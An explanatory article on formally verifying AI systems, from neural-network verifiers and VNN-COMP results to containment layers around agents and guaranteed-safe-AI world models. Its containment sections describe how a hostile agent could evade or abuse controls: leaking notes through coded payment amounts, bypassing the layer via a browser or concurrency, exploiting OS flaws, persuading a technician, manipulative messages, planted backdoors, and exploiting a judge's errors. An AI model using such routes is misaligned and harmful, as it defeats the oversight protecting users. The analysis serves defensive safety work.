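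The strongest verifiers first bound each unit with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. These bounds are tighter because they preserve some of the relations that intervals lose. The verifiers then split cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

### The cost in the worst case

Each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so a verifier may have to check 2^n cases for a network with n such units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that no verifier is likely to avoid this kind of growth on every network. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. NP-complete problems are a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A fast method for any one would solve them all, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

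The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each clue in the puzzle states that at least one of three things is true, such as "A, or B, or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check it:

```
clue = 1 - relu(1 - (A + B + (1 - C)))
```

The result is 1 if any part of the clue is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up the results for n clues, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total n. (A few more units force each input to be close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

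Whether a network satisfies such a property is decidable, unlike whether an arbitrary program does harm, because a verifier can work through all the cases. But a network with 300 units could require checking 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Anyone can confirm that a property fails by running the network on one bad input, but there may be no short proof that a property holds. The worst case doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, and many trained networks are much easier.

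### Advice for aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units, takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

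The verifier split a unit into cases only after repeatedly failing to resolve it in other ways. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Checking one property still took about 110 hours in total across 41 of the networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

Katz and colleagues proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They found an input on which a different network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property, which failed on 35 networks, stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring choice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This can happen because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was therefore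 wrong. None of the proofs establish that aircraft following the advice won't collide, because that also depends on how they fly.

A different kind of property, local robustness, requires that no small change to a chosen input alters the advice. Proof time rises steeply with the size of the change. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each number in the input could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when it could vary by 0.1. Katz and colleagues could also prove a version that covers all inputs at once, but only for small networks.

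### The 2026 competition

Developers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, which gives them all the same questions and runs them on machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

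Three of the verifiers, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The table gives the winner's results on four of the sets. "Refuted" means it found an input for which the property fails.

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
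| Classifies small images, such as digits | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Sorts photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Draws a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | About 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network that draws vehicles can have about 18 times as many parameters as the largest photograph classifier, but it has only five inputs, and the verifier left one question in 21 undecided, compared with one in five for the photographs. These proportions shouldn't be taken as typical of trained networks, because the people who set the questions chose them partly for their difficulty and removed photograph questions that a simple method could already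 prove.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. The competition included networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of them labels 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66 per cent of the photographs that the label stays correct when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network are only 57 per cent labelled correctly and 35 per cent proved to stay correct. Networks trained without regard to verification label well over 90 per cent correctly.

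The verifiers themselves are not fully reliable. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for a new verifier with a bug in the code that reports bad inputs. One difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers, so a property that barely holds in the proof might fail when the network runs. The organisers include questions with known answers, some of them logic puzzles converted into networks much as Katz and colleagues did. Others contain hidden bad inputs that the usual searches miss, to catch verifiers that report a proof too readily. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a small independent program could check them, as the kernels of Coq and Lean check proofs about software.

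### From these networks to frontier models

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. The leading AI companies seldom publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. The difference is greater for transformers, the type of network that language models use. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers each, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger one. The designers of the two transformers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

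Loose bounds are a bigger obstacle than size alone. Carrying intervals through a network takes only about twice as much computation as running it, so a company could do this for its largest model. But the bounds would almost certainly be useless, because looseness in one layer carries into the next. In the thermometer network, the range for `y` was twice as wide as the truth after a single layer of ReLU units. If every layer doubled the width, the range after 60 layers would be about 10^18 times too wide. Splitting cases tightens the bounds, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

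The questions would also have to cover far more inputs. Each question about photographs concerns one picture and its near neighbours, which almost certainly don't include a picture that someone takes tomorrow. A builder who needs assurance before switching on a superintelligence would want a proof about every input it could receive, which is closer to the global property that Katz and colleagues could prove only for small networks.

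Verifiers may well improve. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on a range representation meant for large GPT models. Builders could also verify a small network with a narrow job inside a larger system, and ACAS Xu shows that this can be worthwhile.

### No formal property for "harmless"

Even with a verifier fast enough for the largest models, developers would still need to specify a property for it to check. Unusually, the developers of ACAS Xu already had a table of intended advice, but nobody has one for a model that answers questions on any subject.

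Local robustness avoids the problem for photographs, because it requires only that the label stay the same. But this is a weak requirement, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is robust. For text it can be the wrong requirement, because changing "edible" to "inedible" in a question about mushrooms should change the answer.

One of the competition's sets, safeNLP, shows what researchers must do to turn a question about sentences into one that can be proved. In half of the set, a network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers took one such sentence and used software to misspell and rephrase it. A separate language model converted each version into a list of numbers, which gives a point in a 30-dimensional space. The researchers drew the smallest box containing all the points, and the verifier had 20 seconds to show that the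 network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

The proof about the box is rigorous, but the box only loosely matches what sentences mean. A new way of asking the question might fall outside it, and a sentence with a different meaning might fall inside. The proof also covers only the network that the verifier checked, which has 128 ReLU units, and not the much larger language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

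Developers could use a second network to judge whether a text is harmful, and try to prove that the first network never produces text that the judge would reject. But the proof would not protect against kinds of harm that the judge overlooks, so the developers would still need a specification for the judge. Proving that a plan is harmless would also require a world model, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to build one.

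Some useful properties of text are easy to state, such as never printing a particular password. But if software can check a property on each output as it appears, builders can block the outputs that fail and don't need a proof about the weights. Proofs about weights are most valuable where blocking outputs is unsafe. For example, if a filter withholds bad advice from an aircraft that is about to collide, the aircraft still lacks the good advice it needs.

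In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. The word "verified" makes this easy because it can describe very different results. For a neural network, it might mean that a property holds for every state an aircraft's sensors can report, or that the network gives a few dozen photographs the same labels when their brightness changes slightly.

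### Proofs built on an explanation

Someone who understood how a network works might need to consider far fewer cases to verify it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn such explanations into proofs.

The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and found that they all do it in much the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in a sequence contributes to the output. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies it to the output.

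There are only 64^4 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could also check every one. They compared this brute-force proof with shorter ones that use the explanation. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three internal paths separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
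| Also use how attention grows with the numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use a simplified account of attention, with crude limits on what it leaves out | About 4 million | 28.4% |

The second proof examines only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the results to bound the network's errors on the rest. It needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower, so understanding the network clearly helped. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding, and the guarantees were tighter where the explanation matched the network more closely.

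These are guarantees about averages. With a guarantee of 95.3 per cent, the network could still be wrong on about 790,000 sequences, and the proof doesn't show which ones. That may be acceptable for measuring performance, but an analyst looking for rare, disastrous behaviour needs to know about those cases.

The explanations are also incomplete. Besides the main mechanism, each network has small effects with no apparent pattern. Removing one group of them left the average accuracy at 99.9 per cent, but a proof must include them and allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.1. If the errors are in random directions, they typically add up to about 1, but the proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues consider this a key challenge, and their networks have only one layer.

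*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to test explanations, including those obtained by other methods. An accurate and simple explanation should produce a short proof with a tight guarantee, while a poor one should produce a guarantee too weak to be useful. This demanding test could keep analysts from accepting a plausible explanation that accounts for little of what a model does. But it requires a task that someone has already defined, such as naming the largest number, so it doesn't supply the missing definition of harm.

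Interpretability might eventually help with specification as well. A specification could cover what happens inside the system, as Arbital's principle that an AI should never start searching for a way out of its box does. If researchers could say precisely what such a search looks like in the weights, they could try to prove that a network doesn't contain one. No accepted formal definition exists yet, and the proof would have to cover the parts of the network that nobody can explain. A model that became dangerous only on reading one rare phrase could have nearly perfect average accuracy, and the weights responsible might look like noise. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls the training of certain kinds of network can plant behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect.

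## Verifying the software between an AI and the world

Ordinary software turns an AI agent's output into actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. Even if nobody can verify the AI's weights, programmers can write this software to be verifiable, as the seL4 team did with their kernel. Without proving anything about the AI itself, they then try to prove that the software never does anything forbidden, whatever the AI tells it to do.

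Moon and Varshney call this containment verification and call the software between the AI and the world the containment layer. They compare this layer with a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose control, and with a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever the cause. Both devices work even if the rest of the plant has failed.

Fixed rules outside the model were already the most common defence in late 2026, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that help maintain industrial machinery. Most such rules are simple. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of refusing any payment above a set amount. With a limit of £100 per payment, an agent could still make a thousand payments of £99. To enforce a daily limit, the software has to keep a running total, and someone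 has to show that the total will always be correct.

### An agent that can spend £100 a day

Suppose Ana gives an AI agent access to her notes and her bank account. Her policy has two rules: the agent may read only files in her notes folder, and the payments sent on any one day may total at most £100. The layer accepts two kinds of action and refuses everything else:

```
read(name):           if "/" not in name:
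                          read that file in Ana's folder
pay(payee, amount):   if amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
                          spent = spent + amount
                          send the payment
at midnight:          spent = 0
```

A hostile agent might try these actions in order.

| Action | `spent` before | What the layer does | `spent` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £60 | 0 | Sends it | 60 |
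| Pay £60 again | 60 | Refuses | 60 |
| Pay −£500 | 60 | Refuses | 60 |
| Read `../diary.txt` | 60 | Refuses | 60 |
| Pay £40 | 60 | Sends it | 100 |
| Pay £1 | 100 | Refuses | 100 |

The check for slashes enforces the first rule, as it did in the ten-line program. For the second, Ana needs an invariant that covers every sequence of actions. She uses the statement that the total sent today is at most `spent`, and `spent` is at most 100. "`spent` is at most 100" would be too weak alone, because it limits a number in the layer's memory and not the money that has left her account.

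- At the start of each day, both totals are zero.
- Reading a file changes neither total, and nor does a refused action.
- An accepted payment raises `spent` by its amount, and the check keeps `spent` at or below 100. It raises the total sent by the same amount, or by nothing if the bank rejects it.

The total sent therefore never exceeds £100. The layer counts each payment before sending it, so a failed payment still uses up some of the allowance. This is a small inconvenience, but if the layer sent the money first and crashed before updating `spent`, it would have no record of the payment. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language with a verified checker for agents, takes the same approach.

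Without the condition `amount > 0`, a payment of −£500 would pass the check and lower `spent` from 60 to −440. The bank would presumably reject the payment, so the total sent would still be £60. The third case of the proof would then fail, and Ana would see from the failure that the agent could go on to spend another £540.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions, so the same three cases cover a language model, a random number generator and a superintelligence that has spent a year studying the layer's code. Ana also avoids undecidability because she never has to predict what the agent will do.

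### The theorem behind the example

Moon and Varshney model the AI as an oracle, which here means a procedure that may return any action the interface allows. The earlier meaning of the word was an AI that only answers questions. In Ana's case, the oracle could return `read` with any name or `pay` with any payee and amount. The verifier has to show that the policy holds for every possible choice.

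They describe the layer as a transition system, with a set of states, a starting state and rules for moving between them. For each state and action, the rules give the possible next states and the boundary event, which is the effect on the outside world. If `spent` is 60 and the agent pays £40, the event is a £40 payment and `spent` becomes 100. If the layer refuses an action, the event is that nothing happens. The policy is a condition on each step, and it can refer to the action, the event, and the states before and after.

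The theorem involves two of these systems. One is an abstract model, simple enough for someone to prove that it obeys the policy. The other describes the actual layer, which might store a list of payments where the model has a single total. Moon and Varshney connect the two by a form of refinement that has three conditions:

- The layer and the model start in matching states.
- For every step the layer can take, the model can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the two end in matching states.
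- If the model's step obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the layer.

Matching the events matters because a layer's records can be wrong. A layer that recorded a £40 payment while sending £400 would satisfy any rule about its records, but that step would have no match in the model.

By the soundness theorem, if the model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions and the layer refines the model, then the layer obeys the policy at every step, whatever AI is connected to it.

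The proof is by induction and applies to any AI and any run of the layer. The layer and the model start in matching states. Each time the AI chooses an action and the layer takes a step, refinement guarantees that the model can take a step with the same action that leaves the two in matching states. Repeating this for each action produces a run of the model with exactly the actions that the AI chose. The model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, including this one, so the layer obeys it too.

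The AI may base each action on everything that has happened so far, including earlier refusals, or it may act at random. Either way it produces a sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every such sequence. The mathematics is short, and most of the work is establishing the two premises for real software.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph of steps, and the action each step returns determines which step runs next. The interface they verified has four kinds of action. Under the policy, an agent may read files only within a chosen folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

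The proof consists of six modules in Dafny. Anthropic's Claude models generated the specification, the model of the software and the proof for two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent. Moon and Varshney don't report working hours, so the effort is hard to compare with the 20 person-years for seL4. They also compiled the verified code into Python and tested it with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events.

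A language model that writes both a specification and its proof may produce a specification so weak that any program would meet it. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. For comparison, they also ran the model with access to the code. Each specification also had to pass three checks: Dafny had to be able to read it, the proof had to fail when the pipeline removed most of the invariant, and the proof had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible mistake.

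Every specification passed, but one contained a rule that restricted nothing. The template for the safety property had a list for tool calls, but the second agent stored the documents it had read in a different list. Because of this mismatch, a language model with access to the code left the list of tool calls empty. With no calls to check, the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was automatically satisfied, and nothing restricted which documents the agent read. Without access to the code, the model had treated reading a document as a tool call, so the rule still restricted something. Moon and Varshney report this problem themselves and recommend an additional check for empty lists.

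The rule about files may also have a gap. The theorem requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the address of the chosen folder. The path `/home/ana/notes/../diary.txt` starts with the address of Ana's notes folder but leads to her diary. If the test compares only the text, as its name `StartsWith` suggests, the theorem permits the escape that line 5 of Ana's program prevents. The software might resolve the dots before the test, but the theorem doesn't require that. Dafny can't detect this kind of gap, because the proof is valid.

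Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, to future work. Writing the policies may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of code, since the AI-written security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* came to 77,700 lines. *Tether* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that one agent policy keeps seven safety properties over any number of actions, but warns that writing a realistic policy can be tedious and error-prone.

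Changing a policy can also have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, with a checker that uses the first permission that fits. Suppose someone widens the first permission, which covers B, to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again, which the old policy forbade. Their tool tests whether a change keeps every legitimate sequence of actions possible. On 51 changes that they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept those sequences possible and none of the 30 that didn't. But a change the tool approves can still be unsafe. Raising the number of permitted emails from one to two blocks no legitimate sequence, but it allows a second email that the user didn't want.

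### Effects that bypass the layer

The theorem applies to the real world only if every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the layer. If Ana's agent could also use a browser logged in to her bank, it could spend any amount, and the proof would still be valid. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's tools, notes that the principle predates the field of agent security, as does the advice to keep the protecting mechanism small enough to verify.

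The requirement can fail for mundane reasons. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), which describes a design in which a separate process approves each action, mentions misconfigured network access, debugging ports left open, and test programs connected directly to the service behind the layer. Anthropic and its partner made a similar mistake when both believed their test machines had no internet access.

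A permitted action can also be too broad. If the layer offers `run(command)` and executes any command, a proof that the agent only runs commands is useless. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then no stronger than the limits on the command. The most useful agents of 2026 tend to have an action like this for running their own code, so their builders must rely on a sandbox.

The theorem also doesn't cover Python, the operating system, the hardware, or actions that happen at the same time. Suppose two copies of Ana's layer share one total of £60, and each receives a request to pay £40. Both read £60, both approve the payment, and the day's spending reaches £140. Her proof and those by Shivakumar and colleagues assume that one action finishes before the next starts.

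Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable AI is more likely to find a place where the assumptions fail. A superintelligence couldn't exceed Ana's limit by choosing payments cleverly, but it might find a flaw in the operating system, as someone eventually found Copy Fail. Still, the proof shows where an attack would have to come from, and defenders can replace parts of the trusted base with verified ones such as seL4.

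*Governable AI* (2025) proposes a stricter separation, in which the AI runs on its own device and only a rule-enforcing module can reach the machinery. It assumes that all attacks come through software, and explicitly excludes the case of a robot soldering the AI's output directly to the control circuits. This assumption is reasonable for today's systems, but a superintelligence might persuade a technician to make that connection.

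### Harm through permitted actions

Even if every assumption holds, an agent can do harm without breaking the policy. Ana's policy limits how much the agent spends but not whom it pays, so the agent could send a fraudster £100 every day, or £36,500 a year.

The agent could also use payments to leak Ana's notes. Suppose it sends an accomplice 1p for the letter A, 2p for B, and so on up to 26p for Z. Even if every letter cost 26p, the daily limit of £100 would be enough to send 384 letters. The agent would still be reading only permitted files and staying within the spending limit. Ana could prevent both abuses by allowing payments only to a fixed list of payees, but she would have to think of the abuses first.

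The problem is greater when the action is a message. Suppose Ana adds `send(text)`, which shows her a message on her own screen. The layer can guarantee who receives messages, how long they are and how many are sent. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the text means. If the agent writes "Your account has been hacked, so move your savings here" and Ana transfers £20,000 herself, the transfer does not pass through the layer.

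An AI without a body often needs a person to act for it. *The case for physical AI safety* cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there. According to that account, he gave up waiting for the truck he was supposed to destroy and went home. A containment layer that controlled files, payments and network access would not stop such a message.

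In a narrow field, software can check some of the content of an agent's messages. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may send a report to one person, once, after a trusted tool has removed the private parts. Their checker records where each piece of text came from, so the agent can't substitute the original report. *ConfGuard* compares the values in an agent's requests with a physical model of the machine and rejects those inconsistent with it. Both checks work because someone has already specified precisely what counts as an acceptable message.

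### Replacing outputs that a judge rejects

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a filter that could cover any output. After the AI produces an output, the judge function decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the system discards it and returns a substitute that the judge accepts. The paper's example is a network that rates its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The rating should lie between 0 and 1, and if the network produces 1.3, the filter can return 1 instead. The judge then accepts every output the system returns, and nobody has to verify the network.

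The AI and the judge must both finish their calculations, and every input needs an acceptable substitute. Refusing a payment is a safe substitute, but withholding advice from an aircraft may not be. A judge that checks each £40 payment separately would approve ten in a row, so it needs to keep a running total, as Ana's layer does.

Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge. A daily limit is easy to write as a function, but a test for harmful advice is not. A language model could act as the judge, but it would miss some kinds of harm, and consulting it takes time. *NOMOS* reports that simulations took 74 per cent longer on average with a rebuilt version of one defence that consults a language model on every action.

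A learned judge is also vulnerable to an AI that searches for outputs the judge will accept. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one harmful output in 10,000. An AI that tries harmful outputs at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average, so operators could protect themselves by stopping it at its first rejection. That safeguard fails against an AI that can predict the judge's mistakes, because it needs only one attempt.

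### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* proposes checking proofs about software before running it. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets the recipient's specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Ana could accept a program from a stranger if it came with a proof that it writes only to her notes folder. The checker can be very small. The one for the proof system Metamath has about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

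They want to build this check into what they call provably compliant hardware, such as a processor that runs only programs with a valid proof. Other machines would apply similar rules to physical actions. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software, the processors, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would fail at every stage. Such hardware would also make a containment layer harder to bypass, because a processor could block any agent that lacks one.

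The programs would need proofs, and Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect neural networks to have them. They hope that AI will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that an AI may need general intelligence before it can rewrite its own knowledge, and that it could be too late by then. Builders could ask for a proof about only the layer around the network, but they would get no more than containment verification already provides.

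The hardware doesn't exist yet either. The paper's own list of open problems includes a formal theory of physical devices, sensors that give provably valid readings, and proofs that a device will detect every possible kind of tampering. If a device destroys its keys when it detects tampering, an attacker could disable it by setting off the detector. Every manufacturer of powerful processors would also have to cooperate, since an AI could run without a proof on chips from a single factory that refused.

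Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a proof of safety is enough. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. It's true that a property with no proof can be violated, but for some safe systems the only proof might be an exhaustive check too long for anyone to carry out. So the argument doesn't show that every system without a known proof has a flaw an AI could find, though it is a good reason to prefer systems with proofs.

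A co-author's reply to a review of the proposal, *Provably safe AI*, describes the aim as making even powerful systems obey rules that humanity selects. A machine that makes DNA would therefore need a precise rule about which sequences are dangerous, and no checker can supply that rule.

### Limits that software cannot change

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues for restricting a robot's speed, force and reach through its physical construction, so that the limits don't depend on software. He compares this to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high and can't be stopped by persuasion. Checks on text can't replace these limits. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that such checks don't establish whether a movement respects the limits of the robot's hardware and surroundings.

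For instance, a 10-kilogram robot arm moving at 2 metres per second has 20 joules of kinetic energy. If its gears limit it to 0.25 metres per second, it has at most about 0.3 joules, whatever its software does. An engineer can calculate this limit from the arm's mass and the gears' design, without knowing anything about the AI.

Young presents this as a research agenda for AI with a body and hasn't yet built such a system. The obvious weakness is that slow, gentle movements can also do harm, such as giving a patient the wrong pills or opening a gas valve. *Open questions in physical AI safety* objects that this kind of protection keeps a robot from bumping into people but doesn't safeguard the AI's decisions. That is a fair criticism of relying on physical limits alone, although a limit on force is still useful after every other protection has failed. Limits on speed and force also do nothing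 to prevent harm from an AI's advice.

### Advice, code and designs

A verified layer could prevent many of the actions people fear most from a superintelligence, if its assumptions hold. Moon and Varshney mention an AI copying its weights to an outside computer, tampering with the systems that monitor it and making irreversible payments. A superintelligence that can only display text on one screen could do none of these directly. It would have to act through people, who are slower than software and may refuse.

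But the AI's builders want its text so that they can act on it. How well they are protected then depends on whether they can check an output without trusting the AI that wrote it.

Code is the most favourable case for verification because it has a precise meaning. The builders can demand a proof with every program and run the program inside another verified layer. They can then use it even if its author is hostile, provided that the specification correctly describes what they want. They lose this protection if someone copies an unproved program to an ordinary computer.

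Some other answers are hard to find but easy to check. A superintelligence might find a timetable for a thousand delivery drivers, and a short program could confirm that no driver has to be in two places at once. Mathematical proofs are similar.

Designs vary more in how well they can be checked. Engineers can recalculate the loads on a bridge with their own model of steel, whoever designed it, but nobody can reliably predict from a new drug's molecular structure everything it will do in the body. Trials would reveal some of the harm, but perhaps not harm that takes ten years to appear.

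Advice on how to run a company or negotiate a treaty is even harder to verify, because no test can show in advance whether it is good. The reader has to judge the argument for it, and a superintelligence could argue more persuasively for bad advice than most people could for good advice.

Builders could therefore restrict a superintelligence to outputs that software can check, such as proofs, timetables and verified programs. Most people hope for much more from a superintelligence, but this could still be extremely valuable. The operators would have to resist pressure to add free text later, because the proof would not cover what people do after reading that text.

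## Stating what "safe" means and modelling the world

Ana could prove her spending limit because it concerned only the payments themselves. Most of what people want from a safe AI concerns what happens after it acts, such as nobody getting hurt. To prove this, engineers need a world model and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. They can write both for a simple machine in a controlled setting, but nobody knows how to write them for an AI that gives advice or designs new molecules, and faster proof tools won't solve that.

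### Keeping a greenhouse warm

Suppose an AI controls the heater in Ana's greenhouse, where the seedlings die if the temperature falls below 16°C or rises above 24°C. Once a minute, the AI sends the heater the command "on" or "off". A programmer could prove that it never sends anything else, but the AI could still kill the seedlings by sending "off" all night.

Ana therefore needs a world model, and hers has two lines:

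```
heater on:    temperature rises by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees in the next minute
heater off:   temperature falls by 0 to 0.4 degrees in the next minute
```

She also puts a gate between the AI and the heater. Below 18 degrees the gate turns the heater on, and above 22 degrees it turns the heater off, whatever the AI asks for. Between those temperatures, the AI decides. If the greenhouse starts at 20 degrees, its temperature always stays between 17.6 and 22.5:

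- From anywhere between 18 and 22 degrees, one minute can take it no lower than 17.6 and no higher than 22.5.
- Below 18 degrees the heater is on, so the temperature rises, by at most half a degree.
- Above 22 degrees the heater is off, so the temperature stays the same or falls, by at most 0.4 degrees.

Ana has now proved that the seedlings survive whatever the AI decides, but only in her model, which leaves out storms and broken thermometers. If hail smashes a pane and the greenhouse cools even with the heater on, the seedlings may die even though the proof contains no mistake.

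### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for methods that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier in this way. Under their definition, a system qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.
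- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification. Where possible, it errs by including too much.

The guarantee can be a proof, as in the greenhouse, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, the definition also allows an estimate of that limit that approaches the correct value with more computing time. This is weaker because the estimate may still be wrong when someone has to act on it.

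The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet. Ana's greenhouse fails it because her model leaves out hail, which affects the seedlings.

In the full scheme, the AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary boxing, which limits the kinds of channel an AI can use, whereas the verifier checks what the AI sends. They also point out that a world model may be much simpler than the AI it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

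### Levels of models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The table describes five of these levels and applies them to the greenhouse.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | The AI learns from last winter's heating records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts the next temperature |
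| 3 | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully checked | Heating engineers review every equation and its margin of error |
| 4 | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | A proof derives Ana's two lines from the physics of heat, air and glass |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The AI's command is always "on" or "off" |

Few properties hold in every possible world, so the top level may not be the best choice. The example in the last row is the earlier proof about outputs, the one that failed to protect the seedlings.

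Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. Here the examples concern a self-driving car.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People judge the system's behaviour | A panel watches recordings of its journeys |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Drive considerately", with a language model as the judge |
| 3 | A handwritten formal rule for a limited property | The car never exceeds 50 kilometres per hour |
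| 4 | A formal rule that relies on neural networks for some of its concepts | The car never hits a pedestrian, and a network decides what counts as one |
| 6 | A handwritten formal rule for a comprehensive property | The car never harms anyone, with formal definitions of causing and of harm |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | Nobody has written one |

The scales rank levels by safety, not feasibility, so some of the higher levels may never be achieved. Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues think only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. A standard set of tests, the usual evidence about a language model, is at level 2.

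Harm is difficult to define even for one conversation. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on that person's health, savings and family, so a formal rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need to read its beliefs from its weights, and they have no reliable way to do that.

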